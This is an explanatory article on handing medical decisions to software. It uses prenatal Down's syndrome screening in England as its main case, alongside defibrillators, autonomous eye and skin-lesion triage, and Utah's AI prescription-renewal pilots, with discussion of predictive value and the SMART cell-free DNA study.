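# Delegating life-and-death medical decisions to AI: prenatal screening, diagnosis and the limits of machine authority

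## Prenatal tests and the decisions that follow them

Delegating a medical decision to a machine means letting software output determine a step in a patient's care that a doctor, a midwife or the patient would otherwise decide. Prenatal testing is a useful case to study because software has calculated the chance of Down's syndrome for decades, and a result can lead to the termination of a pregnancy. The decision whether to terminate also depends on the parents' values, which no laboratory can measure.

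Some of the conditions are chromosomal. A fetus with Down's syndrome usually has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. The extra copy is of chromosome 18 in Edwards' syndrome and chromosome 13 in Patau's syndrome. Other conditions are structural, such as spina bifida or a malformed heart. The outlook varies widely. According to the National Health Service (NHS) leaflet *Your choices after a higher chance screening result* (2026), everyone with Down's syndrome has some degree of learning disability, and most live into their 60s or longer. About 13% of babies born alive with Edwards' syndrome live past their first birthday, as do about 11% of those born alive with Patau's syndrome.

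This section uses the example of a woman pregnant with one baby in England in 2026, because the NHS there publishes its procedures in detail.

### The offer and the combined test

Her midwife offers screening as part of ordinary antenatal care. The NHS offers it to all eligible pregnant women, according to the overview *NHS Fetal Anomaly Screening Programme (FASP)*. She can accept screening for all three chromosomal conditions, only Down's syndrome, only the other two, or none.

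If she accepts, the combined test comes first, at about 11 to 14 weeks. A sonographer measures the fetus from crown to rump to date the pregnancy, then measures the nuchal translucency, a layer of fluid under the skin at the back of the neck. A blood test measures two substances, PAPP-A and free beta hCG. According to NHS England's handbook chapter *Screening for Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome* (2026), PAPP-A tends to be low in all three conditions, while free beta hCG tends to be high in Down's syndrome and low in the other two. The test also takes account of the woman's age, because the chance of Down's syndrome rises from about 1 in 900 at age 30 to 1 in 100 at 40.

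Software calculates the screening result from measurements supplied by a sonographer and a laboratory. NHS England prescribes the calculation in *Software requirements for Down's syndrome (T21), Edwards' syndrome (T18) and Patau's syndrome* (2025). The program first compares each measurement with the median for similar pregnancies, allowing for gestational age and, where relevant, the woman's weight, smoking, ethnicity and other factors. A PAPP-A value of 0.5, for example, means half the usual level. The program then adjusts the chance based on her age alone, raising or lowering it according to how much more or less common her set of measurements is in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones. A woman screened for all three conditions gets two figures, one for Down's syndrome and a joint one for Edwards' and Patau's syndromes, each in a form such as 1 in 700. If either figure is 1 in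 150 or above, the English cut-off, the report puts her in the "higher chance" group.

Laboratory staff authorise the report. They may recalculate a result only in exceptional circumstances, such as when somebody has entered wrong data. The NHS guidance on learning from incidents, *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome screening* (2025), describes one such case. A woman received a higher-chance result for Down's syndrome, went to counselling and agreed to an invasive test. Before the procedure, her screening midwife discovered that someone had copied the neck measurement wrongly onto the request form. With the correct measurement, the result changed to lower chance. The case involved no AI, but the program had calculated an official risk from a person's copying error.

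Women who come too late for the combined test, or whose sonographer cannot get the neck measurement, can have the quadruple test instead. It uses four blood markers at 14 to 20 weeks and detects fewer cases.

### Screening, diagnosis and two kinds of error

The combined test is a screening test. Health services offer such tests to many people to sort them into higher and lower risk groups. A positive result does not establish that a condition is present, which requires a diagnostic test. Most women with a higher-chance result from the combined test have a baby with none of the three conditions.

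A test's sensitivity, or detection rate, is the share of affected pregnancies that test positive, and its specificity is the share of unaffected pregnancies that test negative. According to NHS England's handbook, the combined test has an expected detection rate of 87% for Down's syndrome and a false positive rate of 2.3%, which is a specificity of 97.7%. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical 100,000 pregnancies, 300 of them with Down's syndrome.

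| Combined test result | Fetus has Down's syndrome | Fetus does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher chance | 261 | 2,293 | 2,554 |
| Lower chance | 39 | 97,407 | 97,446 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The sensitivity is 261 out of 300, and the specificity is 97,407 out of 99,700. Because unaffected pregnancies are so much more common than affected ones, 2,293 women still get an alarming result about an unaffected pregnancy. If all of them had an invasive diagnostic test, which causes a miscarriage in about 1 woman in 200, eleven or twelve unaffected pregnancies would end. Those losses are a large part of the case for a second screening test before the invasive one.

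### The cell-free DNA test

The second test, the cell-free DNA test (also called non-invasive prenatal testing, or NIPT), needs only blood from the woman's arm. Loose fragments of DNA circulate in her blood, roughly 90% of them from her own cells and 10% from the placenta. If the fetus has Down's syndrome, fragments of chromosome 21 should be slightly more plentiful than usual. Laboratory machines analyse the fragments, and software works out whether any surplus is large enough to matter. In England, the report classes the chance of each of the three conditions as higher or lower, without giving a number. Results take about two weeks.

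Hill, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Has noninvasive prenatal testing impacted termination of pregnancy and live birth rates*, put the test's sensitivity for Down's syndrome at 99% and its specificity at 99.5%. If those rates held for the 2,554 women in the table's higher-chance row, and the two tests made their errors independently, about 258 of the 261 affected pregnancies and about 11 of the 2,293 unaffected ones would test positive again.

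Cell-free DNA testing is still a screening test. The DNA comes from the placenta, which in rare cases differs genetically from the fetus (confined placental mosaicism). The test can also give no result (a "no-call"), for example when the sample contains too little placental DNA. The woman can then repeat the test, go straight to a diagnostic test, or stop testing.

The National Disease Registration Service's *Non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT)* (2026) reports that the NHS evaluated the test between June 2021 and September 2024. It became a routine part of the pathway on 1 April 2026, according to an update notice to NHS England's *Down's syndrome, Edwards' syndrome and Patau's syndrome* (2026). Women in England can have it on the NHS only after a higher-chance result from the combined or quadruple test, so a woman whose highest calculated chance is 1 in 151 does not qualify.

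In the United States, *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Consult Series #74* (Rink, Dugoff and Kuller, 2025) recommends making the cell-free DNA test available to every pregnant patient from the start, with no earlier calculation to decide who qualifies and with the right to decline it. Under the English arrangement, a formula determines who is offered a more accurate test.

### The anomaly scan

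The woman can have a detailed ultrasound scan from 18 weeks to 20 weeks and 6 days of pregnancy, whatever she chose earlier. A sonographer checks a set list of structures for 11 conditions, including spina bifida, cleft lip, congenital heart disease and gastroschisis, in which the bowel develops outside the abdomen. The sonographer produces the result by getting the right views and judging them, but software that reads the images is beginning to take over parts of that work.

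The scan can also reveal conditions that NHS England leaves out of the programme because it lacks the data to set a standard for how many a sonographer should find. Sonographers still report every significant finding, and the handbook chapter *20-week screening scan* advises a woman who does not want to know to consider not having the scan. A clear scan does not rule out every condition, because many chromosomal conditions leave no visible sign and doctors or midwives find some defects only when they examine the newborn. If the sonographer suspects a problem, the woman gets a referral and an offer of further tests.

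### Chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis

A higher-chance screening result or an unexpected scan finding can lead to a diagnostic test. In chorionic villus sampling, usually at 11 to 14 weeks, a doctor takes a small sample of the placenta, most often with a fine needle through the abdomen. In amniocentesis, usually after 15 weeks, the doctor takes some of the fluid around the fetus, which contains fetal cells. Laboratory staff then examine the chromosomes directly.

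A first result arrives in about three days, and its reliability depends on the sample. Amniotic fluid reflects the baby's own DNA, but placental tissue may not, which is also why the cell-free DNA test can mislead. If the rapid placental result is positive but the ultrasound scan looks normal, the laboratory may need to do a further test that takes about two weeks. In *Screening in pregnancy* (2026), the NHS advises waiting for that second result before ending a pregnancy.

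Even a diagnostic test that establishes that a fetus has Down's syndrome cannot establish how severe the learning disability will be. A normal result rules out most, but not all, chromosomal and genetic conditions.

### Counselling and the choice

Health professionals handle the conversations that follow test results. After a higher-chance cell-free DNA result, the woman should have an appointment within three working days with a professional who knows the test. If a diagnostic test confirms a condition, she should be able to talk to a consultant paediatrician, a geneticist or a genetic counsellor. NHS England's *Evaluation of how NHS public information supports decision-making about screening tests* found that 81% of women felt well informed throughout the cell-free DNA process, and that midwives were the source they valued most. Many also struggled to remember the details, which they had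 heard aloud along with a lot of other information about pregnancy.

The woman then decides whether to continue or end the pregnancy, and the test result does not determine her choice. Hill and colleagues followed up women in the North Thames region whose cell-free DNA test had indicated Down's syndrome. Among the 43 whose outcomes they could trace, 27 ended the pregnancy, 15 continued and one had a stillbirth. At least 12 of the 15 who continued never had an invasive test to confirm the result.

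The audit is small and covers one region, but it is consistent with an earlier trial at eight British maternity units. Among women in that trial who learned that the fetus had Down's syndrome, 93% of those who went straight to an invasive test ended the pregnancy, compared with 70% of those who had the cell-free DNA test first. This difference could have arisen even if the cell-free DNA test changed no one's mind. Women who already expect to continue the pregnancy have good reason to choose the test that carries no risk of miscarriage, and some want the result only so that they can prepare.

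### What "automated" covers

The combined test uses a fixed formula, so the same measurements always give the same answer. People chose the formula's form, anyone with access can inspect its parameters, and a statistician could check every step. CAP's *First Trimester 'Combined' Testing (NT/PAPP-A/Free-Beta)*, a sheet of worked examples from the College of American Pathologists, uses parameters from 1998. One example is a woman aged 25 and a half. Her fetus's neck measurement is 1.7 times the median, her free beta hCG is 0.7 times the median and her PAPP-A is 0.3 times the median. Her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome at term is 1 in 310. If her PAPP-A were 0.1 times the median and nothing else changed, her chance would be 1 in 110, which in England would put her in the higher-chance group.

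A neural network, by contrast, learns from labelled examples, such as ultrasound images that experts have marked normal or abnormal. A training procedure gradually adjusts a very large number of numerical weights in the network until its outputs match the labels. The finished network may respond to patterns that nobody specified, and the reason for any one output is hard to recover. Many and Many (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, describe networks that measure the fetus and flag possible anomalies, often with high accuracy. They also found that most of the published evidence comes from existing records, and that comparatively few developers have tested their tools prospectively or on data from other hospitals.

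The two overlap a little. Statisticians also estimated the screening formula's parameters from past pregnancies, and Many and Many count even simple regression models as machine learning. The practical difference is how much of the calculation a person can follow and correct.

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, reply in prose and could be used in obstetrics to draft notes, explain results or answer patients' questions. Many and Many found that the evidence for the models in this field still comes largely from examination-style tests, and they warn that the models can produce false information in confident language. In the prenatal pathway, a language model would most naturally be used for counselling, which people have so far done.

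### How the results bear on life and death

This software affects the outcome of a pregnancy only through what people do with its results. False positives and false negatives cause different kinds of harm.

A false positive can lead to the loss of an unaffected pregnancy. The woman may miscarry after an invasive test that she would not otherwise have had, or she may end the pregnancy based on a screening result alone. To prevent such terminations, the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine advises confirming any positive cell-free DNA result with an invasive diagnostic test before a termination, in a recommendation published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP).

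A woman with a false negative is not offered the next test. The 39 women in the table's lower-chance row whose fetus has Down's syndrome would not be offered the cell-free DNA test, and a woman with a wrongly reassuring cell-free DNA result would not be offered a diagnostic test. Some of these parents would have ended the pregnancy if they had known, and others would have continued it and had months to prepare.

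Detection can also keep a baby alive. *20-week screening scan pathway requirements* (2024) lists finding conditions that benefit from treatment among the purposes of the anomaly scan. A newborn with a serious heart defect may need a specialist team within hours, and early results let families and doctors plan where and when the birth should happen. If a sonographer or a program misses such a defect, a baby whose parents never considered ending the pregnancy may die.

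## What it means to hand a medical decision to a machine

If a program misses a heart defect on a scan, the harm depends partly on whether anybody else looks at the images. A sonographer who has to study them anyway may catch the defect, but if the scan ends as soon as the program finds nothing, the baby may die. Two hospitals could differ in this way while running the same software, so inspecting the software will not show how much either of them has delegated.

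Delegating a medical decision means letting a system's output settle a step in care that a person would otherwise have settled. An output settles a step if it determines what happens next to the patient without anyone first having to form a view of that particular case.

The words "would otherwise have settled" exclude laboratory instruments from the definition. An analyser that measures the PAPP-A in a blood sample replaces nobody's judgement, because no midwife would estimate it by eye. Software that decides whether a woman's chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome is high enough to justify another test does replace a judgement, because a doctor would otherwise have to make that decision. The words "without anyone first having to" mean that the definition includes systems a doctor may overrule but has no duty to check, since such a system settles every case the doctor does not open.

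Assistive AI produces output that a clinician must interpret before anything happens to the patient. With autonomous AI, the output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. The distinction is less clear in practice. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States, found no shared definition of "agentic" AI, the industry's current term for systems that carry out several steps on their own. It also found that healthcare products promoted as autonomous were running under near-total human oversight.

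### Seven steps and four questions

A medical decision is usually a chain of smaller ones. In the combined test, a sonographer and a laboratory take measurements, software turns them into a score, and a cut-off classifies the woman as higher or lower chance. A laboratory reports the result or withholds it. A midwife may refer the woman for a further test, a specialist may recommend a course of action, and someone makes the final decision. A machine can take over any one of these seven steps without taking over the others, so "the AI decides" is usually too vague a claim to argue about.

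For each step in a medical decision, it helps to ask who decides it, what happens if nobody acts, who can stop it in the time available, and whether anyone can undo it afterwards. People tend to forget the second question. Suppose software drafts a prescription that a doctor can approve or reject. If the draft waits for her signature and she overlooks it, the patient goes without the drug. If the draft goes to the pharmacy unless she objects and she overlooks it, the patient takes the drug. She has the same formal power in both cases, but the clinic has delegated the prescription only in the second.

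### Defibrillators

Many railway stations and gyms have an automated external defibrillator on the wall. When someone collapses, a bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest and the device analyses the heart's electrical rhythm. A shock can stop some rhythms, chiefly ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping, but it does not help with others, including a flat line. If the device detects a rhythm that a shock could stop, a fully automatic model warns people to stand clear and delivers the shock. A semi-automatic model charges itself and tells the bystander to press a button.

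The bystander who presses a defibrillator's shock button looks like the decision-maker but decides almost nothing. Most bystanders could not read a heart trace. They can hold back the shock because somebody is touching the patient, which is a useful safeguard but has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The device typically applies rules that engineers wrote and tested, so this familiar case of a machine making a life-and-death decision relies little on machine learning.

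If nobody acts, the patient dies within minutes, before a cardiologist could arrive to give a second opinion. Nearly everyone who collapses in a station would want the shock. The defibrillator checks the rhythm again about two minutes later, so it soon detects a failed shock. A shock can't be undone, but failing to shock someone whose heart has stopped pumping is usually a far worse error than giving an unnecessary shock. Some people have refused resuscitation in advance, but the device cannot detect this, and only a person who knows about the refusal can stop it.

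Doctors also implant small defibrillators in people at high risk, and these work without a bystander. They sometimes misread a fast but harmless rhythm and give a conscious patient a painful shock, but the patient accepted that risk beforehand. Doctors can reprogramme the device, and a dying patient can ask them to switch the shocks off. People therefore keep control over whether the device should give shocks at all, even though it decides when to give each one.

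### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often with few symptoms until late. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous system for detecting this damage, meaning that no doctor interprets the images. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either reports more than mild disease and recommends a visit to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another test in a year.

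*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, argues for letting AI perform eye examinations because only ophthalmologists and optometrists used to do them, and they make up about 0.02% of Americans. Abramoff has an interest in the argument, since he founded the company that makes the system, but the shortage is real, and some patients would get no eye examination without the machine.

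The software classifies and refers patients but does not treat them. If it reports disease that is not there, an eye specialist will examine the patient and find the error, and the patient will have made an unnecessary visit. If it misses disease, no specialist sees the patient. The main safeguard then is next year's test, which works fairly well if the patient comes back, because the disease usually advances slowly.

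### Skin lesions

British hospitals have gone further, using AI to rule out skin cancer in patients whose doctors had referred them urgently. HealthDay (2026) reported results that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented in Vienna in the autumn of 2026. At two hospital sites, the pathway first confirmed that each image was dermoscopic, meaning taken through a magnifying skin lens, and good enough to use. The AI then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses. It discharged patients whose lesions it classified as benign without any clinician reviewing them, and sent high-risk cases to a dermatologist for remote assessment.

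The pathway handled 8,391 patients, and 86% agreed to an autonomous decision. The AI marked 37% of cases for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, it discharged 31% and 25%. If those shares apply to everyone on the pathway, the AI discharged roughly 2,100 to 2,600 people. Remote dermatologists discharged about another quarter at each site.

The gains for the hospitals look substantial. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care, and the researchers estimated that the pathway saved clinicians 2,851 hours. But patients may not get a diagnosis any sooner. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) used public data from 24 NHS trusts and found no consistent fall in the share of people waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis after trusts brought in such a system. Some trusts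 improved and others got worse.

Thomas and colleagues found few false negatives and no adverse outcomes during the follow-up they had. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a missed melanoma can take months or years to turn up. A laboratory can identify a lesion that a surgeon has removed, but when the AI discharges a patient, the only evidence that it was right is that nothing bad turns up later. The discharge also gives the patient a reason to stop worrying about the lesion. A grant from La Roche-Posay, a L'Oréal skincare brand, partly funded the study.

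Use of the technology is expanding before longer follow-up is available. On 6 October 2026, Skin Analytics, the company behind it, announced in *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) that NHS England's South East region was adopting it, and called this the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. Earlier that year, the company had launched a version for use on a standard smartphone (Skin Analytics, 2026).

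### Prescriptions in Utah

Unlike the eye and skin systems, which sort patients, the programmes in Utah send them drugs. State and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the first result, a chatbot from the company Doctronic that has handled refill requests since January 2026.

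The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure for renewing prescriptions. Despite its title, all the parties had signed it by late October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and compares it with Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else the patient takes, and whether they have any side effects, allergies or recent changes in health. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid painkiller.

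The system must hand the case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the database shows a newer prescription, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system, can send it to one. When a reporter for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* tried to renew a normally eligible drug in Salt Lake City, the system refused and transferred the request to a doctor by video.

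Two other Utah programmes follow a similar plan. Legion also renews existing prescriptions, under terms that the Utah Department of Commerce has summarised. Nolla Health's app went beyond renewals in October 2026 and began issuing first prescriptions for acne, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported. In each programme, doctors at first review prescriptions before they are issued, then review them afterwards, and later review only a sample.

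| Programme | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement required | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

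Doctronic's software is assistive for its first 250 patients, because a doctor must approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Under the plan, it becomes autonomous from patient 251 onward, even if the software itself has not changed, because prescriptions go out before a doctor reads about them.

Doctronic's programme was still in its first phase seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Next Web's headline, *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*, therefore described a stage the programme had not reached, although the article explains that doctors were still checking every refill.

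#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it was live. They argued on medical grounds that a refill is a fresh clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose if necessary, and make sure the drug still works. Without that check, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

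State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. This is a good answer about the first phase, but it does little to address the board's main worry about a system that authorises refills without a doctor. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected in May that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

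The state's own analysis partly supported the doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a prescription database leaves out, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge notes and diagnoses that the patient does not mention. The office argued that people are often no better informed when they approve refills. A covering doctor may clear a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, in some cases a 30-day supply, without the prescriber's approval. That is a fair point, since the person who "would otherwise have settled" the matter may have decided very little. But the office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's programme covers.

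It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or see a doctor by video. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding rules for blood thinners. Before each refill, the chatbot would ask about signs of bleeding, new drugs that interact with blood thinners, and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor around day 90.

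In the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reported, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and in 97% of cases either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. If Legion's agreement rate is defined the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would meet its 98% threshold. But *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

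These figures do not resolve the question about missing records, because the reviewing doctors judged each renewal only on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a failing kidney, the doctor would not see it either. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

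#### A first prescription for acne

Nolla's app delegates more of the decision to software than Doctronic's chatbot does. The patient's phone scans their face, the software scores the acne, and the system picks a treatment that no doctor has chosen for that patient before. The stakes are much lower, though, because the app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the programme takes only adults with mild to moderate acne, excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, and requires the company to report adverse events within 24 hours.

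The app also checks in with patients every week. Those who are not improving move on to a clinician, as the company's chief medical adviser explained in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the programme, and as a result a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

The next system, from August AI, is more like Doctronic's. It will renew prescriptions for long-term medicines after screening for drug interactions and suicidality, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

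### What makes a decision easier to hand over

Few medical decisions are like a defibrillator's decision to shock. The goal is agreed, there is no time for review, and the result is visible within minutes. The eye clinics, the skin clinics and the Utah companies face no such emergency. Their argument rests on the shortage of specialists, whom people wait weeks or months to see.

A shortage of doctors is a reason to hand a decision to a machine, though a weaker one than an emergency, because a health service can train more dermatologists but cannot station a cardiologist in every gym. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. But Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem, and a chatbot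 removes only part of that difficulty.

The doctor and patient who started a drug have already chosen the goal of treatment, which is a large part of why renewing the prescription looks like clerical work. The licensing board argues, in effect, that this goal can go out of date. A blood pressure tablet that suited a patient last year may be wrong for her now that her kidneys are weaker, and someone has to check to find that out.

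Reversing a medical decision depends on someone noticing that it was wrong. A patient whose face starts to peel can stop using the cream that evening. A patient discharged from a skin clinic can go back to their doctor, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. With a blood thinner, the first sign of trouble may be a bleed. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) describes a meeting at which Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, worried about this sort of delay. He feared that nothing would happen until some patients had died.

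### Prenatal screening and the results that nobody reviews

The table applies the four questions to the combined test in England.

| Step | Who or what settles it | If nobody acts | Who can stop or correct it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sonographer and laboratory | There is no result | Sonographer, by measuring again | Yes, for a few weeks |
| Score | Software | The figure stands | Laboratory staff, if the data were wrong | Yes, if someone finds the error |
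| Classify | Software, using the national cut-off | The group stands | Laboratory staff, if the data were wrong | Yes, if someone finds the error |
| Report or withhold | Laboratory staff | No report goes out | Laboratory staff | No, she cannot unlearn it |
| Refer | A national rule, which staff carry out | Routine care continues | The woman, by declining | Partly, while later tests remain possible |
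| Recommend | Health professionals, who explain the options | She has less to go on | The woman, by asking someone else | Usually |
| Decide | The woman | The pregnancy continues | The woman, until a procedure begins | Not after a termination |

Software produces the score, and people handle the steps before and after it. This division makes some sense because everyone involved wants the score to be correct. The last step has no such agreed goal, since two women with the same result may want opposite things.

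The division differs between the two possible results. In the previous section's hypothetical 100,000 pregnancies, the combined test gives 2,554 women a higher-chance result for Down's syndrome. Each of these women then talks to a professional, can have a second screening test or a diagnostic test, and may see a specialist, so several people consider her case before anything irreversible happens. The other 97,446 women get a lower-chance result. Laboratory staff authorise each report but do not reconsider whether that particular woman should have another test, and she returns to routine antenatal care.

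When software classifies a pregnant woman's combined test result as lower-chance, the chromosomal part of her screening ends without any clinician having to form a view of her case. The NHS has therefore delegated that step to software, which uses a fixed formula and no neural network. The skin clinics made news by closing between a quarter and a third of their cases this way, compared with about 97% for the combined test. These figures somewhat understate how much the skin clinics delegate, because a pregnant woman still sees midwives and has an anomaly scan later. But many chromosomal conditions produce no signs that the scan can detect.

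The copying error in the previous section produced a higher-chance result, and a midwife caught it before the invasive procedure. If the error had instead produced a lower-chance result, there would have been no procedure to prepare for, and no midwife would have had a reason to go back to the form.

About 1 in 2,500 women with a lower-chance result is carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome. In most of these cases the measurements looked ordinary and nobody made a mistake. A midwife who reviewed every lower-chance result would see the same measurements and have no better way than the formula of picking out the 39 affected pregnancies, so the missed cases do not in themselves justify such a review. A more accurate test or a lower cut-off could find some of these pregnancies. Checks across thousands of results could also reveal a badly calibrated machine or a sonographer whose measurements run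 small, which no review of a single case would show.

There are decent reasons for watching positive results more closely than negative ones. A positive result can lead within days to an invasive test or a termination, and the health service contributes to any harm that follows. A missed condition leaves the woman roughly where she would have been without screening, though not exactly, since she accepted the test to find out and may have turned down other tests because the result reassured her.

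The anomaly scan does not yet work like this, because a sonographer looks at every fetus. If a hospital let software clear normal scans the way the skin clinics let it clear benign moles, no person would judge the images from most scans, including any in which the software had missed a heart defect.

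## How a risk score becomes a positive or negative result

The combined test uses a cut-off of 1 in 150 to classify a calculated risk as positive or negative. How far a woman should trust a positive result depends on both how common the condition is and how well the test works. Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

### Positive predictive value

A test's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct. People often confuse it with sensitivity, but the two can differ widely. In the earlier example of 100,000 pregnancies, the combined test detected 87% of the fetuses with Down's syndrome, yet only 261 of its 2,554 higher-chance results were correct, a positive predictive value of about 10%.

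Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects the two figures. Let p be the share of pregnancies with the condition, s the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The affected pregnancies that test positive make up s × p of the total. The unaffected ones that test positive make up f × (1 − p). Dividing the correct positives by all the positives gives:

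Positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 100,000 pregnant women take a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.034%. The table compares a condition that affects 1 pregnancy in 1,000 with one that affects 1 in 5,000.

| | 1 in 1,000 affected | 1 in 5,000 affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected pregnancies | 100 | 20 |
| Correct positives | 95 | 19 |
| False positives | 34 | 34 |
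| Positive predictive value | 95 out of 129, or 74% | 19 out of 53, or 36% |

The number of correct positives falls by four fifths, while the number of false positives stays the same because nearly all the pregnancies are unaffected in both cases. Even if a laboratory ran the same machines and software equally well for both conditions, most positives would be correct for one and false for the other.

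The order of tests matters for the same reason. In England, women are offered the cell-free DNA test only after a higher-chance result, when their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome already averages about 1 in 10. In the earlier example, 258 affected and 11 unaffected pregnancies then tested positive again, so 96% of those positives were correct. Offering the test to everyone would lower the share of positives that are correct, but it would reach the 39 affected pregnancies that the combined test missed.

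### The SMART study

In early studies of the cell-free DNA test, researchers often did not know for certain which results were right, because most babies never had a chromosome test. *Cell-free DNA screening for trisomies 21, 18, and 13 in pregnancies* (Dar, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2022) reported on SMART, a study designed to fix this. It enrolled 20,194 women at 21 centres in six countries and sought a DNA sample from every fetus or newborn, usually from the dried blood spots that health services already collect after birth. An independent laboratory analysed those samples without knowing the screening results.

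The researchers obtained both results for 17,851 pregnancies. Of these, 100 had Down's syndrome, 18 had Edwards' syndrome and 15 had Patau's syndrome. The cell-free DNA test gave 138 high-risk results, of which 123 were correct. It also gave low-risk results in two affected pregnancies, which were discovered at 19 weeks when ultrasound scans showed structural problems.

The researchers then grouped women by their risk before the test and compared the groups. The higher-risk group consisted of women with an abnormal result from earlier screening or ultrasound, and women aged 35 or over with no other screening result. The table gives the share of positive results that were correct in each group.

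| Condition | Higher prior risk | Lower prior risk |
|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome | 79 of 81 (97.5%) | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Edwards' syndrome | 13 of 16 (81.3%) | 3 of 6 (50.0%) |
| Patau's syndrome | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| All three | 97 of 103 (94.2%) | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |

Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, since sensitivity and specificity were similar in the two groups and only the prior risk differed much. Some of the individual figures are uncertain. The 50% for Edwards' syndrome is based on six women, and chance could explain the gap between the groups for any one condition, but it is much less likely to explain the gap across all three. The women were also fairly old, with a median age of 34, so in a younger population a smaller share of positives would probably be correct.

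Natera, the company that makes the test, sponsored the study and helped design it. Two of the clinical investigators had the majority vote on the design and the interpretation of the data, and a university centre matched the test results to the outcomes.

The laboratory called a result high-risk if the calculated risk was 1 in 100 or more. Of these positive results, 89% were correct, so most of the scores must have been far above the cut-off. If most had been close to it, only a few in every hundred would have been correct. With the combined test, however, many women's scores fall near the cut-off, so a small change to it would change many of their results.

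### When the test gives no result

The cell-free DNA test gave no result for 602 women (3.4%) in SMART after their first blood sample. The laboratory offered them a repeat test, and 427 accepted. In the end, 287 women still had no result.

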